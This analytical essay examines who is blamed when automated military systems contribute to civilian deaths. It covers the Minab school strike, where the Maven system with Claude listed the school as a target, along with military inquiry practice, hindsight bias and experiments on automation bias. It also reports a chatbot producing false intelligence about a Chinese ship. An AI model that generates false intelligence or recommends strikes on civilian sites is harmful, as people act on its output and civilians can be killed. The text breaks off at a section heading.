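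The reviewers were relying on an inaccurate record. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the supposed naval building seemed to have become a school, and noted it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database planners use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

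The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Its age doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the wall was up by 2016 and should have been visible in an image from about 2019. Someone still had to compare that image with an older one or look up the site. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, then helped planners choose from the listed sites. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can also suggest targets, help rank them and identify the unit best placed to strike each one. Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Albergotti says Claude's job was to scan and summarize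 documents, while The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If Albergotti is right, Claude may have had little to do with picking the school.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. After a month the total had reached 13,000.

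Maven still had a human in the loop. Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike a target and must distinguish military from civilian objects. A separate check on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. In July, 25 senators cited a more damaging press report in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). According to that report, warnings in the system had marked the intelligence as dated, and people had ignored them for "expediency".

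### People or AI

Suspicion fell on AI first. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, and news outlets had reported that American forces used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran. Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role at Minab.

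On 18 March Albergotti reported in Semafor, an online news outlet, that people were to blame, not AI. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed those who gather intelligence and compile the target lists. He wrote that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed target that people had already listed. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

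People did create the false record, but Albergotti's last point is weaker because it describes an AI system that searches public sources for signs that a target has changed. Nothing suggests that the military was using Maven this way. Software that takes its targets from an outdated database will repeat the database's mistakes.

In September Bloomberg published a different account from people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military records still labelled the school an IRGC facility, and Maven listed it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, an omission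 Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role.

Bloomberg's sources were anonymous too, but they had taken part in the review, so their account deserves more weight. It adds to the March account more than contradicts it. People left a false entry in the database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. If the sources are right, this was automation bias. The recommendation gave reviewers no new information about the building, because it was based on the same false entry. Officers in 2003 may have made a similar mistake when they treated reports from two Patriot batteries as independent.

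The UN mission published its findings in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base next door had hit it by accident. That conclusion is compatible with a database error, since planners can deliberately aim at a building without knowing it is a school. News accounts differ on the alleged war crime. Anzalone quotes the mission as finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

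On 23 October, David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg had not reported anything to the contrary. If so, how much that person is to blame depends on what they knew. An officer who saw a warning about old intelligence and approved the strike anyway is much more to blame than one who saw an ordinary entry on a list of a thousand.

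In November, former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them might not be able to keep up. As with Aegis and Patriot, a system can work as programmed and still be badly suited to the people who supervise it.

In another incident during the same war, AI itself appears to have produced the false information. In the spring, an analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* describes how the resulting report wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons programme. US Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the report, and American forces prepared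 to board the ship in the Middle East. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. CNN disclosed the incident on 18 September, citing four sources, according to Torres's *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (2026). Three senior senators then asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and Minab, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

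### What both labels leave out

Calling the Minab strike "human error" draws attention to the analysts and the officer who approved it, although at least one analyst had spotted the school seven years earlier. Calling it "AI error" draws attention to the software and suggests that better software is the remedy. Both labels can obscure the role of the people who decided how fast to strike, how many staff to keep and how long to keep using an old database.

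| Reported failure | Who was in a position to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as military | The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database and its delayed replacement |
| The analyst's note stayed in an unconnected tool | Those who ran the intelligence systems |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Central Command, which decided how to use Maven and prepare its staff |
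| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Pentagon leaders, who cut the specialists' numbers |
| Someone approved the strike despite warnings about old intelligence | The approving officer, and those who set the pace |

The Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. If checking a target for signs of civilian use took an hour, to use an illustrative figure, ten people working 40 hours a week could check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person would need 25 weeks.

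A full team might still have missed the school. Current and former staff told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger programme would have prevented civilian casualties in Iran. The argument against the cuts is therefore that they removed one of the few checks that did not depend on an accurate target database.

The pace of the campaign also mattered. Suppose that one listed site in 1,000 has, unnoticed, become a civilian site such as a school or clinic since the last update. A campaign against 100 targets will probably hit none of these sites, but one against 13,000 will hit about 13. A system that speeds up targeting can therefore lead to more deaths of this kind without introducing any new errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many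 targets as possible. He thought its leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

None of this excuses the commander who approved the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The commander had far more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and could have had the intelligence vetted. Anyone who skipped that step, or ignored a warning that the intelligence was old, deserves a good share of the blame.

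Shanahan also called targeting a moribund career field, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If the Pentagon punished only the approving officer, that officer would be a moral crumple zone for those who had let the field decline, even if the officer had also been careless.

Elish's account predicts that the Pentagon would protect the technology's reputation, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon's own review found fault with how people used Maven. Even so, "too much confidence in Maven" describes a mistake by Maven's users. It doesn't address whether the designers should have made the age of the intelligence harder to ignore, or whether commanders gave users time to question a recommendation.

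### The unpublished review

An independent investigation began in March. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In a CNN report that KEYT carried, an official attributed the delay since then to a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon had barred the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from investigating major incidents such as Minab.

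The 25 senators asked for the complete report by 20 July. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the findings or announced when it would. It is unclear whether anyone has been disciplined.

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. It is unclear whether Palantir has changed Maven. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might well have flagged the school at Minab. But reviewers would need the time and authority to act on the warning, and people had reportedly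 ignored earlier warnings in order to save time.

The Pentagon is also short of people to oversee the AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, the month of the strike.

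## How military investigations arrive at individual fault

The investigators of the Minab strike submitted their findings to Central Command, the headquarters that had run it. This is normal in the US armed forces, where a commander usually opens an investigation, sets its questions and decides whether to accept the findings. Other kinds of inquiry work differently, and the choice of inquiry affects whether the operators or the people above them are found at fault.

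### Kinds of inquiry

The US Army's usual inquiry is the AR 15-6 investigation, named after a regulation, the Department of the Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016). Any commander can appoint one for a minor matter, but only a senior commander can appoint one for a fatal accident. For friendly fire, the head of the regional command convenes the investigation or delegates the task. The rules of evidence are looser than a court's, and a finding needs only more evidence for it than against it. Courts-martial require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an investigation can find an officer at fault on evidence too weak to convict him. The investigating officer may recommend anything that follows from the findings, including discipline, and the commander who approves the report may change or reject any of it.

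The Navy's equivalent is the command investigation. A commander appoints the investigator in writing, defines the scope and normally allows 30 days. The standard of proof is generally the same as the Army's. The Naval Justice School's *JAGMAN Investigations Handbook* (2024) tells investigators that their opinions and recommendations "should address responsibility and accountability". An investigator who favours discipline should suggest the charges and the type of hearing, but not the punishment, and attach a draft of any letter of reprimand.

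A serious accident also gets a separate safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent another accident. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) normally assigns this investigation in friendly-fire cases to the service that suffered most of the losses. Safety investigators look for causes and recommend remedies, and they don't have to prove fault to a legal standard. They can promise witnesses confidentiality. Testimony given under that promise and the investigators' own conclusions are privileged, and US Marine Corps training slides state that nobody may use privileged information as evidence for disciplinary or administrative action. If the investigators discover a crime that helped cause the accident, they must suspend their work and notify the authorities.

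In October 2008, Britain replaced its boards of inquiry, one of which had examined the Tornado's loss, with service inquiries. These establish facts, generally on the balance of probabilities, and recommend ways to prevent a recurrence. A witness's evidence is inadmissible against anyone at a disciplinary hearing or criminal trial, except to prove perjury. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Armed Forces (Service Inquiries) Regulations 2008* (2008) justifies this rule by citing the need for "complete frankness".

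In Britain, the head of the Defence Safety Authority convenes inquiries into military air accidents. The military regulation on *Service Inquiries and Non-Statutory Inquiries* requires panel members from outside the chain of command involved, and usually a president from another service. According to the authority, its inquiries are the only service inquiries convened by someone outside a military chain of command. The police or the armed forces may still investigate the same accident separately for possible charges.

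Who gets blamed can depend on the standard of proof. In 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. The board of inquiry did not find the dead pilots negligent, but two senior officers who reviewed its report found them grossly negligent. RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only when there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". In 2011 a review led by Lord Philip, a retired judge, concluded that the evidence had never met that standard, and the government set the finding aside.

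The NTSB is a civilian agency that becomes involved when a military accident also affects civilians. It names a probable cause and makes recommendations, but cannot punish anyone or force the Navy to change its ships. When military and civil aircraft collide, its investigation takes priority, and military members cannot help decide the probable cause. According to *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), a joint instruction for the US services, relevant witness testimony becomes public, but courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence. The NTSB therefore explains accidents publicly and does not promise witnesses secrecy, unlike military safety investigations, which promise secrecy but keep their explanations private.

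### What steers an inquiry towards the operator

The Army says commanders should not appoint an investigation that will examine their own policies or decisions. But for friendly fire, the Department of Defense makes the regional commander responsible for convening the legal investigation, which gathers evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. That commander also endorses the safety investigation, and may have approved the rules of engagement or sent a battery into the field without its radios.

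Rank is another obstacle. An Army investigating officer must normally outrank everyone whose conduct he examines. If the evidence leads to someone more senior, he has to report this, and the commander must usually find a higher-ranking replacement or open a separate inquiry. Generally, only the Army's top leaders and its inspector general can authorize an investigation of a general's misconduct. These rules make sense, because a captain can hardly judge a colonel freely, but they require new appointments only when the evidence leads up the hierarchy. Majors and colonels also get ten working days to answer an adverse finding before a commander approves it, while more junior soldiers have a right to reply only if someone proposes action against them.

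The terms of reference can have the same effect. Army investigators normally need permission to go beyond the questions they were given, although under the regulation they are also supposed to address policy, training and leadership where relevant. The head of the Navy praised the Stark inquiry for focusing on the ship, and Iran's accident investigators put the military's decisions outside their scope. Recommendations must also be feasible, and the Department of the Army mentions a unit's lack of resources as one reason they might not be. A unit can retrain a sergeant, but a recommendation to redesign a radar display has to go to another organization, which may ignore it.

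Investigators also get more evidence about operators than about a weapon's designers. Army investigators generally have no power to subpoena witnesses and cannot compel a contractor's employees to testify, so the engineers who chose a weapon's classification criteria may decline. The Naval Justice School advises investigators to leave classified information out of their reports unless it is essential, and the details of how a weapon classifies targets are usually secret. The school's general checklist of documents to collect includes logs, rules, personnel files and medical records, but no design documents. The tapes from the Vincennes showed that a console operator had called up a track number for five seconds, but not why the Navy had accepted large screens that could not show changes in altitude.

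Some of the missing material does reach the safety investigation. For serious accidents involving a weapon system, the safety report must include a hazard analysis by the office that manages the system, with ways to make human error less likely. But the safety investigators' findings are privileged, so the people best qualified to explain why an operator pressed the wrong button mostly do so in private. The public is more likely to see the legal investigation, which may not include anyone who works full-time on safety.

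### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34 percent on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent, and they were largely unaware that knowing the result had influenced them.

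Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether hindsight bias affects judgements of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said yes. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent found the city negligent. Warning participants about the bias made no significant difference.

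Experts are vulnerable to a similar bias. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Strictly speaking, this is outcome bias, because the reviewers judged the care by how badly the case ended.

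None of these experiments used military investigators, but an officer reviewing a shootdown is in much the same position as the anaesthesiologists. He is judging a fellow professional, and he knows that the "missile" was a friendly jet. That knowledge makes the clues that pointed to a jet stand out and the clues that pointed to a missile look weak. Hindsight can also make a designer's mistake look obvious, since anyone can now see that a landing Tornado might meet Patriot's criteria for a missile. But it probably hurts operators more, because investigators have a detailed record of the last minute before firing and usually know much less about a design meeting years earlier.

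### The Tornado loss as a failure of control

Investigators can reduce the focus on the last minute by asking what each level of the organization should have done to prevent the accident. Nancy Leveson, who also co-wrote the systems analysis of the Black Hawk shootdown, developed a method for this called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem in which each level of an organization should impose constraints on the level below and get feedback about whether they are working. The analyst lists the constraints that would have prevented the accident, then asks who should have enforced each one and why they did not.

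*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, applied this method to the Tornado. One constraint was that friendly aircraft must be identifiable even if the main method fails. At the battery, the only working method was the encrypted IFF mode, and the crew believed it was enough. Battalion headquarters had knowingly let the battery operate without a data link, possibly because it also trusted the IFF. The RAF wing had tested only the encrypted mode on the ground, and the coalition's top headquarters had no policy requiring further checks in flight. Several levels of command relied on the same transponder, and nobody was responsible for noticing if it stopped working.

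The analysis also shifts responsibility for the overly broad missile criteria. McCarthy argues that battalion headquarters could have radioed narrower criteria through the neighbouring battery for the crew to type in. If he is right, people in Kuwait could have fixed the problem before the shootdown without waiting for new software.

At higher levels of command, the land headquarters did not warn its batteries that friendly aircraft were flying nearby, and the air headquarters set approach routes without considering where the batteries were. The two had exchanged liaison officers to prevent this. Investigators looking for the soldiers' errors would have found almost none of these causes, because the soldiers made no decisions about routes, liaison or IFF tests.

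The RAF board had already found many of the same problems, so the method adds less here than it would to an inquiry that blamed the crew. McCarthy also relied on published summaries and had to guess at some of the reasons. His diagram of who controlled whom stops at the coalition headquarters in Qatar and omits Raytheon and the Army offices that bought and tested Patriot. Even this analysis therefore leaves out who approved such broad criteria and whether anyone had tested them against friendly aircraft. A list of missing constraints can also be biased by hindsight, since it is easy to think of the right rule after an accident.

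### The cases compared

The table covers the inquiries that published enough to compare.

| Case | Inquiry | Main cause it named | Design or equipment findings | Known punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | US Navy | Poor leadership and an unready watch | Faulty equipment | Two reprimands |
| Vincennes, 1988 | US Navy | Crew's false reports under stress | Aegis worked as designed, but the displays needed study | None; one letter withdrawn |
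| Black Hawks, 1994 | US Air Force board | A chain from unclear guidance to the pilots' misidentification | Cause of the IFF failure not established | One acquittal; reprimands and bans from duty |
| Tornado, 2003 | US Central Command | Failure of the Tornado's transponder | The same failure | None |
| Tornado, 2003 | RAF board | No single cause; eight factors | Missile criteria too broad; no warning of IFF failure | None |
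| Fitzgerald, 2017 | NTSB | Bridge team's failure to act early | None among its main causes | One guilty plea; two letters of censure |
| McCain, 2017 | NTSB | Navy's poor oversight | Touch screens made errors more likely | Two guilty pleas |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Iranian civil aviation authority | Misaligned launcher | No account of what the operator's screen showed | Ten convictions |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | US Navy | Captain's decision to fire | Faulty IFF and data link | Not published |

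Most of these inquiries found something wrong with the equipment, but none is known to have led to punishment for anyone who designed or bought it. The two Tornado inquiries show how much the choice of investigator matters, since each attributed most of the causes to the other country. But outside investigators do not always assign fault above the operators. The NTSB reached different conclusions about the two collisions of 2017, which suggests that it was following the evidence.

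### Just culture and the substitution test

A just culture is a workplace where people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for recklessness. The psychologist James Reason, who popularized the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), proposed a series of questions for distinguishing the two. They ask whether the person intended the harm, whether drugs or alcohol were involved, and whether the person knowingly broke a rule and that rule was workable. If the answers don't settle the matter, the next step is the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston.

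The test is to imagine a colleague with similar training and experience in the same position, knowing only what the person under investigation knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same thing, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person at the console is likely to make the same mistake. If most colleagues would have acted differently, the fault may be personal, although the investigator should still ask whether the person was properly trained and selected.

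Moncrief on Stark does badly on this test, because the crew of USS Coontz had challenged an Iraqi jet and readied their weapons three days earlier. Mitchell, who took over McCain's throttles, does much better, since another sailor with his brief preparation and lack of sleep could easily have made the same mistake. The captain of Vincennes is harder to judge, because the captain of USS Sides read the same airliner correctly but was under much less pressure.

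The test has two weaknesses. The first is that colleagues who know that people died will judge more harshly, as the anaesthesiologists did. An inquiry could avoid this by running the scenario in a simulator with crews who don't know the outcome. If eight out of ten crews also fired, it would be hard to call the original crew careless. The second weakness is that a whole unit can have bad habits. Black Hawk pilots routinely used the wrong IFF code inside the no-fly zone, so a substitute would have done so too. That excuses the individual pilot, but somebody was still responsible for noticing that all of them were doing it.

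Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that it matters more who draws the line between honest and culpable mistakes than where the line is. In the US armed forces, a commander usually draws it, and that commander may have helped cause the accident.

### The case for present practice

Armed forces have good reasons to look for individual fault. A service that could never identify who disobeyed an order would soon have trouble enforcing orders. Discipline applies to individuals, so an investigation that might lead to it has to establish what each person did. A US Marine Corps message to commanders distinguishes prosecution, which "promotes justice and enhances good order and discipline", from a safety investigation, which helps to prevent a recurrence. Keeping the two separate lets operators who fear punishment tell safety investigators the truth.

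Investigators also look beyond individual fault more often than critics sometimes suggest. The Army's regulation directs them to consider doctrine, training and resources, and many of the reports in the table did so. Fogarty recommended no discipline for the Vincennes crew, and both Tornado inquiries cleared the soldiers who had fired. A commander's power to overrule an investigator can protect operators as well as harm them.

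These arguments justify separate disciplinary and safety inquiries, but they don't justify letting a commander convene an inquiry into a plan he approved, or keeping the analysis of a weapon's design private when the operator's mistakes are public. Britain's rules for air accidents show that an armed force can put someone outside the chain of command in charge of an inquiry and still leave discipline to a separate process. But the Defence Safety Authority is part of the Ministry of Defence, so it might find it hard to criticize the ministry's decisions about what to buy.

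## Experiments on whom people blame and how well they check machines

Researchers have run experiments, mostly with civilians answering questions online, to test whether people generally blame the human more than the machine and how often an operator notices when a computer is wrong. They can't answer either question from Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the Uber crash, which are well known because people died and others argued about whose fault it was.

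### A car with two drivers

In the best-known experiment on blame, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes in which a car with a main driver and a monitoring driver killed a pedestrian. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course until the monitor wrongly took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. For a machine driver, the researchers combined the ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

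When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame. In the first study, with 786 participants, the average rating was about 86 for a human who wrongly took over and 82 for a machine that did the same, which was not a significant difference. But when both drivers failed, the human's rating was 17 points higher than the machine's. In a second study, 382 participants judged cars that a human and a machine drove together. The study also included a car that drove itself with no human involved. The average ratings when every driver failed were:

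| Who was driving | Car and manufacturer | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 76 | None |
| Machine, with a human monitoring | 60 | 70 |
| Human, with a machine monitoring | 49 | 73 |

The machine makes the same mistake in the first two rows, but it gets 16 points less blame when a human also fails to prevent the death. Participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine as the weaker driver. In a third study, however, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the human got no more blame than the machine.

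*Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2020. By then the researchers had questioned almost 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. The Uber crash fits the double-failure pattern, since the software did not brake in time and Vasquez did not take over. A weapon with a human on the loop can fail the same way if it selects the wrong target and the operator doesn't stop it.

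### Drones, robot soldiers and surgeons

Experiments about weapons seem at first to contradict the idea that operators take the blame when machines fail. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans about military mistakes that killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone was, the less they blamed its operator. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick studied cars and robot soldiers in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*. Similarly, as the human driver or soldier became less involved in the harm, participants shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

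In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the average blame rating for the human fell from 88 when the AI had little agency to 36 when it had a moderate amount. The rating for the AI rose from 49 to 68.

These results don't refute Elish, because blame ought to fall when control falls. A moral crumple zone exists if blame falls too little. Suppose software makes nine tenths of a decision and people still give the operator half the blame. That is less than a pilot with full control would get, but far more than a tenth. To detect a crumple zone, an experimenter would need to know the operator's fair share of blame.

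A better test keeps the human's role the same and changes only the partner. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) did roughly this, comparing a person who worked with an AI with one who worked with another person. When the outcome was bad, participants held the person with the AI partner more responsible. A survey about surgical robots in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* also supports Elish, whose term it uses. Respondents mostly blamed the manufacturer for technical faults, but disagreed about who was responsible when the robot acted autonomously. They still named the surgeon most often, although the surgeon had played only a limited part in the decisions.

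*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a general bias. It reports three studies with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human and a machine each contributed to a harm. Participants put more blame on whichever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed either one, the less they blamed the other.

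The results may differ because Meier and colleagues studied humans and machines that acted independently, whereas one of Awad's two drivers was supposed to monitor the other. Awad and colleagues also found no bias when only one driver was at fault. The experiments suggest that people do not automatically blame the human, but that a human who fails to correct a machine's mistake can draw blame away from the machine and its maker. Operators of automated weapons are often in that position.

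Who appears in the story also affects blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality*, including the AI's developer lowered the human's average blame rating from 50 to 36 and left the AI's unchanged. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that early news reports that leave out the manufacturer could lead people to blame the operator more.

The fact that a court cannot punish a machine may also affect whom people blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, who connect their work to the moral crumple zone, gave 199 American mock jurors stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and 36 percent blamed the AI. They were then told that an AI cannot legally be at fault and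 asked to divide the fault again. Where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the user or the victim in between 27 and 73 percent of cases, depending on the method of calculation, a range too wide to show how common the shift is. The study may still be relevant to weapons, because a court-martial cannot try a missile system and does not normally try its manufacturer.

The philosopher John Danaher has warned that people who want to punish someone for a machine's actions may choose someone who does not deserve it. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, began to test his argument with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, an aircraft bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI.

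People may also judge human operators by a different standard from machines when either choice could cause harm. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which a drone strike would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an artificial agent about equally for either choice. If this applies to real operators, they have an extra reason to fire. The Navy's treatment of Stark and Vincennes followed the same pattern, although the crews' conduct also differed in other ways.

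### Judging a story and judging an officer

Participants in these experiments read a short account of what each driver or soldier did wrong, which people in real cases spend months arguing about. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not know that a fault had silenced the plane's transponder. A reader who knows about the fault is open to the same hindsight bias as an investigator. The experiments could reduce this bias by showing some participants only what the operator saw and asking them, before revealing the outcome, what they would do.

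Online participants also have little in common with the members of a court-martial. The ten officers who acquitted Wang had listened to three weeks of evidence and had to decide whether he was guilty, beyond reasonable doubt, of a specific offence. A rating on a scale requires no such proof and doesn't end anyone's career. The experiments are probably a better guide to how newspaper readers react than to what investigators or courts do.

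The studies also deal mainly with operators, machines and manufacturers. Kneer and Christen asked about the general who sent the aircraft, but none of the studies seems to cover the state that bought the weapon and wrote the rules of engagement. They therefore cannot show whether the public would blame the people whom military inquiries most often overlook.

### Catching a machine's mistake

Whether an operator deserves blame for approving a machine's error depends partly on how easily people can catch such errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst gave a recommendation that was right or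 wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of cases. This figure includes good advice as well as bad, so it measures the influence of advice rather than participants' errors. Switching after AI advice was most common among people who knew a little about AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. But many participants had little reason to trust their own judgement, because they had got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice identifications right, barely better than guessing.

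In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, and estimated that the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent.

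These figures probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because they appear to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent. If they were as accurate in the rounds that counted, the cadets abandoned about one correct identification in nine when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians about one in three. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but that figure seems to include people who were right from the start, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

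The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Military education may be the reason, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and AI became much more familiar in between.

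Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got much worse results with a harder task. Participants in a simulated drone war saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

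| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

If the first group was equally accurate before the robot agreed or disagreed, its members abandoned slightly more than half of their correct identifications. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. In the second experiment, a machine that displayed its assessment only in a text box still changed people's minds 65 percent of the time.

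Participants would have found it hard to notice that the robot was unreliable, though Holbrook and colleagues thought they might have done so because it disagreed half the time and had introduced itself as fallible. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about four times in 12 rounds, compared with about six times for the random one. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct, so they had few ways to find out that they were trusting the robot too much.

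The most important difference between the two tasks is probably that the cadets, in the easier rounds, could check the aircraft against a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image that had appeared for less than a second. Lustig's position on the Vincennes was more like the cadets', because his console showed the correct altitude. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol, an unanswered IFF query and no link to the wider air picture, so they had little to compare with the computer's classification.

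Better displays can help when the machine can estimate its own reliability. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow it in those cases.

### Approving the only option

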